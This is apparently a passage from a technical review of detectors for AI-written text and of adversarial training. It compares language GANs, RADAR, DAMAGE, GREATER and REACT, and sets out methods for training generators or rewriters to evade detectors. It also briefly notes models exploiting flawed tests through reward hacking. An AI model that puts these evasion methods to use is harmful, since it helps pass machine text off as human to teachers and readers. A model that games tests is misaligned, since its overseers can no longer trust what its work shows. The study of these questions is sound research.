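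Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) argued in *Language GANs Falling Short* that comparisons of sentence quality that favoured SeqGAN, LeakGAN and similar models over likelihood-trained models were unfair because they ignored variety. Lowering a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most likely tokens, makes its sentences more fluent but also more alike. Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at a range of temperatures and compared quality at equal levels of diversity.

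Given their results, part of LeakGAN's lead on the artificial language described earlier may simply be reduced variety. LeakGAN scored 7.04 and SeqGAN 8.74, on a measure where lower scores mean more probable text, and real sequences scored 5.75. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature, 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4, and 4.58 at a temperature close to zero. The last score is better than that of the real sequences, but a model at that temperature writes the same sequence over and over, which the measure doesn't penalize.

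Caccia and colleagues measured the quality of generated news sentences by the share of five-word sequences that also occur in real news, and repetitiveness by the overlap between a model's own sentences.

| Source of sentences | Overlap with real news (higher is better) | Overlap with each other (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
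| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The likelihood-trained model beats LeakGAN on both quality and diversity. SeqGAN's sentences are more varied but much worse, so that comparison requires the full range of temperatures. The likelihood-trained model did better there too, and with much less tuning. Caccia and colleagues tried 300 configurations of their own GAN, which combined improvements from several earlier systems, but only 50 of the likelihood-trained model.

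Two further observations suggest that adversarial training itself did the damage. The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as this training began. The best GANs also had the smallest learning rates and a lot of likelihood training beforehand, so adversarial training had changed them least.

Caccia and colleagues took their news results as evidence that exposure bias matters less than the difficulties of GAN training. But exposure bias should do the most harm in long texts, and the sentences in their news dataset average only 27 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about essays.

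Later systems narrowed the gap with likelihood training. ScratchGAN, from de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, was slightly more consistent overall but less consistent within short stretches of text. *ColdGANs* (2020), which uses more cautious sampling during training, describes its result as the first in which a GAN did better than likelihood training.

Wu and colleagues tried a different remedy in TextGAIL, which started from pretrained language models, with GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa as the detector. Pretraining alone was not enough, because SeqGAN's method failed to converge when applied to a pretrained model. TextGAIL also diverged without PPO, and its results became much worse without the human texts mixed in with the generator's output. Those texts made up about 30% of the mixture at first and received a fixed high reward. Wu and colleagues compare this to adding likelihood training,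 so the generator did not learn from the detector's scores alone.

They asked people to compare its output with that of a GPT-2 model trained only by likelihood.

| Task | Average tokens | Prefer TextGAIL | Prefer likelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 11 | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| News sentences | 27 | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Sentences from three given words | 11 | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Story endings | 11 | 60.5% | 23.4% |

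Only the last two differences are statistically significant. On automatic measures, TextGAIL also did better on captions but not on news. Wu and colleagues suspect that the longer news sentences led to worse reward signals, which would fit the credit assignment problem. However, length can't be the whole explanation, because people saw no clear difference in the captions either, and those are as short as the story endings. In both clear successes, the generator responds to a prompt, so the detector can compare its text with a human answer to the same prompt.

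TextGAIL's detector learned something beyond surface style. Wu and colleagues tested whether it could choose the sensible ending of a short story, a task it was not directly trained for. It chose correctly 79% of the time, while a detector without pretraining scored 51%, which is close to guessing.

### What RADAR's detector gained

Hu and colleagues trained RADAR separately on the output of each of eight language models and tested it on four collections of text. They used two paraphrasers in the tests, the one trained alongside the detector and GPT-3.5, which was not used in training. The table compares RADAR with OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and two simple statistics, log rank and entropy. Log rank measures how high each token ranks among a language model's predictions, and entropy measures how uncertain those predictions are.

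| Average AUROC | Original machine text | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5 paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR was much better than the other detectors on text paraphrased by GPT-3.5, but slightly worse on unmodified text. This tradeoff may be partly avoidable, since for one of the eight language models, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.6 improved RADAR's AUROC on both original and paraphrased text.

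RADAR's paraphraser clearly failed to evade its detector, which recognised the paraphrased texts more easily than the originals. Yet the log-rank detector usually ranked the same rewrites as more human than human text. The entropy statistic was nearly useless for detecting the original texts but fairly good at detecting the rewrites. The paraphraser had apparently removed some signs of machine writing and added others.

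Hu and colleagues also chose the final models in a way that favoured the detector. They kept the version of the detector with the highest AUROC on validation texts, together with the paraphraser from the same round. A paraphraser that evaded the detector more successfully in another round would not appear in the results.

RADAR seems to have learned to recognise rewriting itself. It still detected AI-generated text after several rounds of paraphrasing, and it flagged human news articles that GPT-3.5 had paraphrased, which the test counted as machine text. It also detected StealthRL's rewrites, which evaded four other detectors.

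Later tests by others were less favourable. *DAMAGE*, whose three authors work for Pangram, tested RADAR on student essays, many by people writing in a second language. At its default threshold, RADAR caught 71% of machine essays and 79% of humanized ones, but flagged 52% of human essays. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, it caught 3% of machine essays, which is no better than guessing. A competitor ran this test, on essays unlike RADAR's training texts, but a detector that flags 52% of human essays would be unusable in a university.

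### An attacker that frustrated the detector's training

A study from the Swiss university EPFL reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about detection. In *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023) set GPT-2 against a BERT detector of about the same size. They concluded that an attacker with access to the detector's scores and human training texts could stop the detector from learning at all, even if every machine text in its training set had the correct label.

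In one experiment, GPT-2 replaced the small generator in an older GAN that scores each word as well as the whole sentence. The generator still collapsed. The training data were image captions, nearly all of which start with "a", and by the fourth pass through the data GPT-2 was choosing "a" as the second word too, with a probability of 0.99. Scoring each word separately helps only if the scores are right, and here the detector's reward for "a" was so high that it probably outweighed the word-level rewards for rarer words.

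Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues then built a simpler contest in which every token receives the whole text's score, and ran three versions of it.

| Preparation of GPT-2 | BERT's accuracy before the contest | Outcome for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on the captions | Could not tell the two apart | No contest needed |
| None | About 90% | Did not learn to evade |
| Extra training on 30% of the captions and news | 88% | About 40% of texts passed, but their quality collapsed |

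The study's main claim rests on the first row, where the detector failed before GPT-2 had learned anything from the detector's scores. GPT-2 had learned to imitate the human texts so closely that its captions often differed from real ones by only a word or two. Any detector would have trouble with such near-copies, and this result doesn't show whether GPT-2 could write new captions, let alone essays, that pass.

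The attacker did much worse when it was trained on the detector's scores. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues found no general pattern in the texts that scored well in the second version, which may be why GPT-2 didn't learn one. Their training method was also unreliable. In an earlier test that rewarded positive sentiment instead of evasion, about two in five runs brought no improvement. The failures may therefore be due as much to a weak training method as to a strong detector, especially since later researchers got much better results with DPO and GRPO.

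High detector accuracy can be misleading. When the generated captions differed in length from the real ones, BERT reached almost 100% accuracy because length alone was enough to tell them apart.

### Hardening a detector against attacks

For *DAMAGE*, Pangram's researchers trained a detector on ordinary human and machine texts, plus a small amount of text from commercial humanizers. They ran both human and machine documents through the humanizers and kept the original labels, so a humanized human essay still counted as human. The detector therefore had to ignore the effects of humanizing, whereas RADAR's detector learned to treat paraphrasing as a sign of machine text.

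They then attacked this detector by training GPT-4o as a humanizer. They collected humanized essays that the detector had wrongly classified as human, paired each with the machine text it came from, and trained GPT-4o to turn the machine text into the humanized essay. At the default threshold, the detector still caught 93.2% of the new humanizer's output, compared with 100% of ordinary machine essays. At a threshold with 5% false positives, it caught all of the humanizer's output.

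*DAMAGE* concludes that the language model behind a humanizer leaves patterns that further training cannot erase. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the attacker learned from one collection of past successes, in a single round, and never received a score for its own output. The generators in the previous section received thousands of scores and could discover tricks that no existing humanizer used. A threshold with 5% false positives is also very lenient.

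The added robustness was less impressive than it first appears. The table compares the detector with a version trained without humanized text.

| | Without humanized text | With humanized text |
|---|---|---|
| Humanized essays caught at the default threshold | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| Human essays wrongly flagged at the default threshold | 0.27% | 3.40% |
| Humanized essays caught at 5% false positives | 95.7% | 98.3% |

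At the default threshold, the hardened detector misses far fewer humanized essays but wrongly flags more than twelve times as many human-written ones. At equal false positive rates, its advantage shrinks to less than three percentage points. Lowering the original detector's threshold would therefore have produced most of the improvement. Adding low-quality humanizers to the training raised the false positive rate further, to 6%.

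*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returned to training the attacker and detector together. In its system, GREATER, the attacker edits a finished text instead of writing a new one. It uses a substitute model's gradients to estimate which words most affect the detector's output, replaces them one at a time until the classification changes, and then restores any word it didn't need to replace. This gives the attacker the word-level credit that a generator trained on one score lacks. On average, it needed to change only about 7% of a text.

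The detector and the attacker improve in the same training step, so the detector trains on easy attacks first and harder ones later. Stronger attacks during training led to a stronger detector. When Li and colleagues let the attacker query the detector more often, the success rate of paraphrasing fell from 10.8% to 3.5%. Across all the attacks they tried, the average success rate was 5.5%, compared with 45.2% for the same detector without this training.

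GREATER's own attacker was by far the most successful. It defeated the ordinary detector 97% of the time and the hardened one 46% of the time, even though the hardened detector had trained against it. Attacking the hardened detector did take three times as many queries per text. The 5.5% average understates the risk from an attacker that uses the detector's responses, because it includes many attacks that don't.

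Li and colleagues measure attacks only on machine-written texts. A detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so readers need to consider false positives alongside success rates, as RADAR's results on student essays show.

Hardening usually requires a lot of labelled text. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) tested it with only 32 to 256 labelled examples. They found that earlier hardened detectors, including RADAR and GREATER, fell close to chance when a language model rewrote texts to sound more human. In their system, REACT, the attacker's language model stays fixed. It rewrites a passage using two example texts, the most human-looking and the most machine-looking, as judged by a substitute detector. Training updates the substitute detector and adds to the pool of examples. The attacker can therefore improve without facing the credit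 assignment problem, since it imitates a whole text that scored well instead of working out which tokens were responsible.

REACT reached an average F1 score of 93.7, about five points above GREATER, and four attacks succeeded against it 10% of the time on average. With so few examples, joint training can easily become unstable. On one collection with 32 examples, RADAR's accuracy varied by 12 percentage points between random samples of the training data, and REACT's by less than one. On the most difficult collection, however, Fast-DetectGPT, which trains on no labelled examples, was slightly more accurate than REACT on average. The four attacks also came from earlier studies, so REACT was not tested against a generator trained to evade its final version.

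According to a University of Technology Sydney (UTS) entry to the 2026 ELOQUENT lab, the competition in which SHADE took part, hardening a detector against known attacks leaves it unprepared for unusual styles. The experiments above suggest the same. In the GradEscape experiments, for example, retraining a detector against one rewriter left it open to another. A detector learns from the attacks in its training set, and even varied paraphrasers cover only a small part of what a language model can write. Commercial detectors also often classify the output of base models as human. Adding more styles of machine-written text to the training set can close such gaps, but each addition increases the risk of flagging people who write in an unusual way.

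### When the generator gains from the contest

Developers can also use a detector to train a model. For coding and mathematics, they train models with verifiable rewards, which come from checks such as whether a program passes its tests. These checks miss some problems, because a program can pass its tests even if it is a sprawling rewrite of the original code or exploits a flaw in the tests. A model trained this way may also start writing in an unnatural and repetitive style.

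In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) reward the generator for solving the task and add a second reward for answers that a discriminator classifies as human. The discriminator works like a detector but has a different purpose. It trains alongside the generator, learning to distinguish the generator's answers from human ones.

In bug fixing, the generator solved as many problems as one trained on verifiable rewards alone, but made significantly smaller changes to the code. Its stories won more comparisons and were varied and more human-like. In a simple test of reward hacking, where a model can score well by cheating, the second reward nearly eliminated the cheating while scores stayed high. A plausible reason is that people rarely cheat in the example solutions, so cheating is a sign that the model wrote the solution.

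This arrangement avoids some of the problems of a pure contest between generator and discriminator. The rule for the verifiable reward stays fixed, so a generator that drifts into gibberish loses that reward even if the gibberish fools the discriminator. This protection is weaker in story writing, where no test can check whether a story is right. The discriminator also gets human answers to the same tasks, as TextGAIL's detector did in its two successful experiments.

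Such training could make detection harder, even though evasion is not its aim. A model that has lost its stock phrases and uniform structure gives any detector less evidence. It may still keep signs of machine writing that its own discriminator never found, as RADAR's paraphraser did when it evaded detection by one statistic but became detectable by another.

### Who has the advantage

Researchers disagree about which side will win in the long run. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DetectGPT and of the study by Nicks and colleagues, has remarked that evasion may be easier than detection. The Nicks study supports this view, because a modest number of detector scores was enough to weaken strong detectors. The generator also has the easier task in one respect, because it needs only one style that passes, while the detector has to recognise every style a machine might use without flagging human writing.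 Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues advise against using fine-tuned language models as detectors at all, but their own contests don't support advice that general.

Max Spero of Pangram argues that text from frontier models, the most capable ones available, can be detected. He says mode collapse gives their ordinary output a recognisable style, and the humanizers used to hide it are usually language models with habits of their own. Pangram's high accuracy on Claude's text and on humanized text is consistent with this argument, but the figures come from Spero.

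Mitchell and Spero could both be right. Most people who submit machine-generated text have not trained a generator against the detector that checks it, so detection can work well on their text and still fail against the few who have. This could change if someone trained an evasive generator and sold access, since one training run would then serve thousands of customers. The detector's developer could also buy access and train the detector on the generator's output, as GPTZero already does with commercial humanizers.

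The outcome of an experiment also depends on which side adapts last. RADAR's detector got its final update after the paraphraser did and won, while GREATER's attacker worked against a finished detector and succeeded nearly half the time. Outside the laboratory, a university can keep an essay and check it again with next year's detector, when the student can no longer revise it. None of these experiments measures that advantage. Each new check is also another chance to accuse an honest student, so the university would need a stricter threshold for flagging essays.

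Commercial interests affect the evidence on both sides, since Pangram and GPTZero benefit from results showing that the detectors they sell withstand attacks, and humanizer companies benefit from results showing that detectors fail. *DAMAGE* is the only study in this section from a company that sells a detector, and it reports the strongest resistance to an attack aimed at a specific detector. The company had a commercial-scale training set that academic researchers lack, which could explain the result just as well as its commercial interest could. An independent team could settle the matter by training a generator with reinforcement learning against a current commercial detector, letting the company retrain the detector, and repeating the exchange several times on documents of different lengths.

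## Learning from human text directly, without a detector's score

Language models first learn to write by predicting the next token of existing text, which contains the correct token at every position. A generator that trains on human writing this way doesn't have to work out which of its choices lowered a detector's score.

### A target at every token

Training against a detector raises the average reward of texts that the generator writes:

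$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[R(y)\bigr]$$

Likelihood training instead raises the probability that the generator gives to texts that people wrote:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{human}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

A detector gives one score for a 1,000-token document, while a human-written document of that length provides 1,000 training targets. Training on human text maximizes the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each term in the sum pushes up the probability of the token the person chose, given everything before it. The update has the same form as a policy gradient in which every advantage is 1. Equal credit for every token is crude when the generator wrote the text, but it is right here because every token is an example of human writing.

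In the toy model of independent tells, suppose the generator uses a tell at 60% of positions and people use it at 40%, with a separate parameter for each position. If $x_i$ is 1 when the tell is present and 0 otherwise, one human document pushes parameter $i$ by $x_i-0.6$. The average push is −0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.49, so six documents bring the signal-to-noise ratio to 1 at all 1,000 positions. A generator that learns from its total number of tells needs about 1,000 outputs to reach the same ratio. Learning weaker tells from human text requires more documents, about 100 if the rates are 52.5% and 47.5%.

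Human text can also teach choices that the generator almost never makes. Reinforcement learning provides almost no gradient for such choices. In likelihood training, however, the gradient on the human token's logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the generator gave that token, so the correction is largest where the person's choice was least probable. If the generator always ends with a summary, a human essay that ends without one provides a strong correction at that point. Many of the other corrections concern the essay's subject rather than the tells of AI text.

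In theory, the amount of text needed for this kind of training need not grow with document length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a guarantee for choosing the most likely of $M$ candidate models after seeing $n$ documents. If one candidate matches the source of those documents exactly, then with probability at least $1-\rho$,

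$$D_H^2\le\frac{2\log(M/\rho)}{n}$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart the generated and human texts are as distributions. The length $L$ does not appear. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can be at most $D_H$ lower on the generated text than on the human text. At a distance of 0.1, no detector could give the generator's texts an average human-likeness score more than 0.1 below that of human texts, even if the trainer had never used that detector.

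### Why a distinguisher may be unnecessary

Likelihood training already works towards a GAN's goal of making generated text hard to tell from human text, argue Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?* They consider a distinguisher $f$, their term for a detector, that gives each text a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for text it considers generated. Its advantage is

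$$\alpha(f)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{human}}[f(x)]$$

A distinguisher that flags 60% of generated texts and 20% of human ones has an advantage of 0.4, while guessing gives 0.

A simple example is a model that draws each word independently. For this model, likelihood training amounts to counting how often people use each word. Adversarial training would generate samples, detect that "the" appears less often in them than in human text, raise its probability and repeat. If this process ever converged, it would reach the same word frequencies.

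The same equivalence holds for log-linear models, which score a text by a weighted sum of features. The derivative of the likelihood loss with respect to each weight equals the corresponding feature's advantage as a distinguisher between human text and the model's text. Likelihood training therefore stops exactly when no feature distinguishes the two.

For other models, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that any successful distinguisher points to a better model. If $f$ has an advantage of $a$ on the training texts, the adjusted model

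$$\pi'(x)\propto\pi(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}$$

makes suspicious texts rarer and lowers the average loss by at least $a^2/2$, or 0.08 for an advantage of 0.4. Conversely, a model that predicts human text better can serve as a distinguisher, because texts that the old model favours more than the new one does are more likely to be generated.

Making this adjustment exactly would require summing over all possible texts. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid the sum with a distinguisher that judges one token at a time. It receives the beginning of a human text, followed by either the real next token or one from the generator. If its average advantage is $b$, adjusting the next-token probabilities lowers the loss on an $N$-token text by at least $Nb^2/2$. Because the loss can't fall below zero, a generator that starts with a loss of 3 per token needs at most 2,400 adjustments before the available distinguisher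 has an advantage below 0.05.

The first of the argument's two conditions is that the trainer can compute likelihoods. This is easy for a language model but often hard for a model of large images, where GANs have done better.

Second, the generator must be about as powerful as the distinguisher. Suppose a model can only generate people's ages evenly spread between 0 and some maximum. Likelihood training has to set the maximum at the age of the oldest living person, 119 in the paper's example, because any lower value would give that age zero probability. About a sixth of the generated people would then be 100 or older, which anyone would notice. A lower maximum would look more realistic but have a worse likelihood. A more flexible model could do well on both.

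Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do not claim that likelihood training is always better. Their one experiment, with a small SeqGAN and 20-token sequences, checks the next-token inequality and doesn't compare the two training methods. Caccia and colleagues provide stronger practical evidence from comparisons in which likelihood training beat several GANs.

Passing the next-token test also doesn't guarantee that a whole document will pass a detector. For a yes-or-no feature that occurs about half the time, an advantage of 0.025 is a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations per token. In the earlier example with independent tokens, that difference was enough for near-perfect detection at 10,000 tokens.

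### Where the tells come from

A base model has learned only to predict text, so its output should be hard to detect if likelihood training removes most tells. Xu and colleagues tested this by having base models and their instruction-tuned versions continue the first sentences of 256 human-written and 256 machine-written passages. The detectors scored only the continuations. The table shows each detector's average probability of human authorship when Llama-3-8B continued a human-written sentence.

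| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gaps were similar for Qwen3-8B and for machine-written opening sentences. No one had trained the base models to evade detection. In another test, ordinary likelihood training on web text restored much of the human-likeness that the instruction-tuned models had lost. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors mainly recognise the effects of the preceding text and of post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

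Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a second comparison in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They gave base and post-trained models the same human openings from five kinds of writing, including news and college essays, and kept only continuations within 20% of the original's length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag the post-trained models more often, but it also wrongly flagged a lot of human text.

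Anand and colleagues also measured the length of the word sequences that each text shared with a large collection written before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, human texts shared the longest sequences, followed by base-model texts and then post-trained-model texts. This test uses no detector, so the result doesn't depend on how companies train theirs. It also shows that base-model text still differs measurably from human text.

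*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction-tuned models write dense, noun-heavy prose even when a prompt calls for informal writing. The 2026 comparisons add evidence about when in training models develop a style that detectors can recognise.

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning with one score per response, such as a prediction of how much people will like it. Models trained this way learn most quickly about habits that recur throughout a text, so the training could easily produce a uniform style. Anand and colleagues found some support for a shared cause. Suppressing a single direction in the models' internal activations made text from most of the 11 models they tested much harder to detect, while suppressing random directions did not. Detectability barely changed for two models, so a single direction doesn't always account for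 the style. Where it does, a generator should also be able to unlearn the style from relatively few detector scores.

Detector companies also trace the style to post-training. Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) treats detection as identifying an author. It argues that even a very capable assistant still writes like one author, with constrained habits that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning ingrain. The argument is weaker for base models, because they learn to continue text in the styles of many people.

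### Training an assistant on human prose

Further training on human text can change an assistant's style without making its writing worse. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had language models and trained writers imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. When the models received only instructions and examples, Pangram detected 97% of their excerpts and GPTZero 91%. After ChatGPT had trained on an author's complete works, without using either detector's score, the rates were 3% and 0%.

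Readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from the prompted models. After the additional training, they chose ChatGPT's excerpts over the human ones for quality about 58% of the time. When Nicks and colleagues instead trained Llama-2 on the Originality detector's scores, evaluators preferred the text it wrote before this training. The two studies differ in models, tasks and readers, but human examples have the advantage of showing the generator good writing as well as writing that passes a detector.

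The results also suggest that a model trained on human text can learn a style that works against more than one detector. Xu and colleagues tested StealthRL, which had learned to evade open detectors from their scores, on GPTZero and Pangram. It did not strike a useful balance between evading either detector and preserving meaning. Their rewriter, built from a base model without detector scores, did much better, although it lost more of the meaning with each rewrite.

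The method did not work on every model. When Xu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's service, its rewrites preserved the original meaning, but both detectors still identified them as AI-written. Xu and colleagues suspect that the service adds its own post-training, but they could not check this. Chakrabarty and colleagues succeeded with ChatGPT, which suggests that any such obstacle isn't universal.

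### Following instructions and keeping facts straight

A base model continues text but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter base model followed all the instructions in 45% of prompts, compared with 96% for an agent built on Claude Opus 5. Dhingra and Pruthi also found that an agent can evade detectors by drawing on a base model, at up to 30 times the usual cost.

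When an assistant writes the text and a base model rewrites it, each rewrite can change the facts. Dhingra and Pruthi applied the rewriter from Xu and colleagues to answers that had to rely entirely on a supplied document. After rewriting, the share that did so fell from 82% to about 3%. An older paraphraser, Dipper, did no better. Such errors would matter less in a short story than in a medical summary.

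### Errors that build up over a long text

Early language GANs were meant to avoid exposure bias, a weakness of likelihood training that can make a model drift as it continues its own text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured this drift in GPT-2 and an older type of network. Each new word became less predictable as the generated text grew longer, which does not happen in human writing.

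Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same problem in base models with up to about 70 billion parameters, in texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The error on prose shrank very slowly with model size, roughly in proportion to size raised to the power −0.05, so a model 100 times as large would have only about 20% less error.

Their explanation is that a model occasionally produces something it saw only once in training, and this derails what follows. In their simplified theory, after training on $m$ tokens the chance of this at each step is proportional to

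$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. For ordinary prose $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more training data helps very little.

Lowering the temperature or tuning the model to follow instructions reduces the drift, but both also reduce variety. A generator's long texts may therefore either lose coherence or have the uniform style that detectors already recognise. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle avoid this tradeoff if it could predict how uncertain its future text would be, but their procedure is impractical.

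The guarantee that Rohatgi and colleagues restate doesn't rule out this drift, because it assumes that one of the candidate models matches human writing exactly. If the best candidate has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from human text, likelihood training can select a model whose squared distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2L$, until its text is easy to tell apart from human text. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, every training objective that sums losses over tokens has this weakness. One method avoids it, but it requires solving a two-player problem, somewhat like a GAN's, and is impractical for large models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more favourable account of next-token prediction itself and suggests that architecture, training data or optimisation may cause the errors seen in practice.

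Detectors could therefore still have an advantage on long documents, even when the generator has no credit assignment problem. The evasion results for base models and for ChatGPT trained on books don't resolve this, because they come from passages, continuations and excerpts rather than long reports.

### Detectors can learn from base models too

Dhingra and Pruthi recommend that detector developers add base-model text to their training sets. They report that Pangram has described such text as outside its detector's scope, so the high scores for base models don't show that detecting their output is impossible. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector learned to recognise text from GPT-2, which was a base model. Current base models predict human text much better than GPT-2 did, so flagging their output may cause more false positives.

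Dhingra and Pruthi gave their base model two examples and had it answer prompts. Pangram 4 classified an average of 11% of the text in its stories as AI-generated, 60% in its responses to detailed instructions and 85% in its health answers. The model was easier to detect in this format than when it continued a passage, so the format may account for part of these rates. Pangram 4 also classified 88% of the text in Claude's stories as AI-generated after five rounds of rewriting with the method of Xu and colleagues. Their own tests had used an earlier version of Pangram and different texts.

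These improvements depend on the detector's training data and don't make the generator's credit assignment harder. The difficulty of credit assignment protects a detector only against generators that learn from its score. Limiting queries, rounding the scores or adding noise to them has no effect on a generator that trains only on human text.
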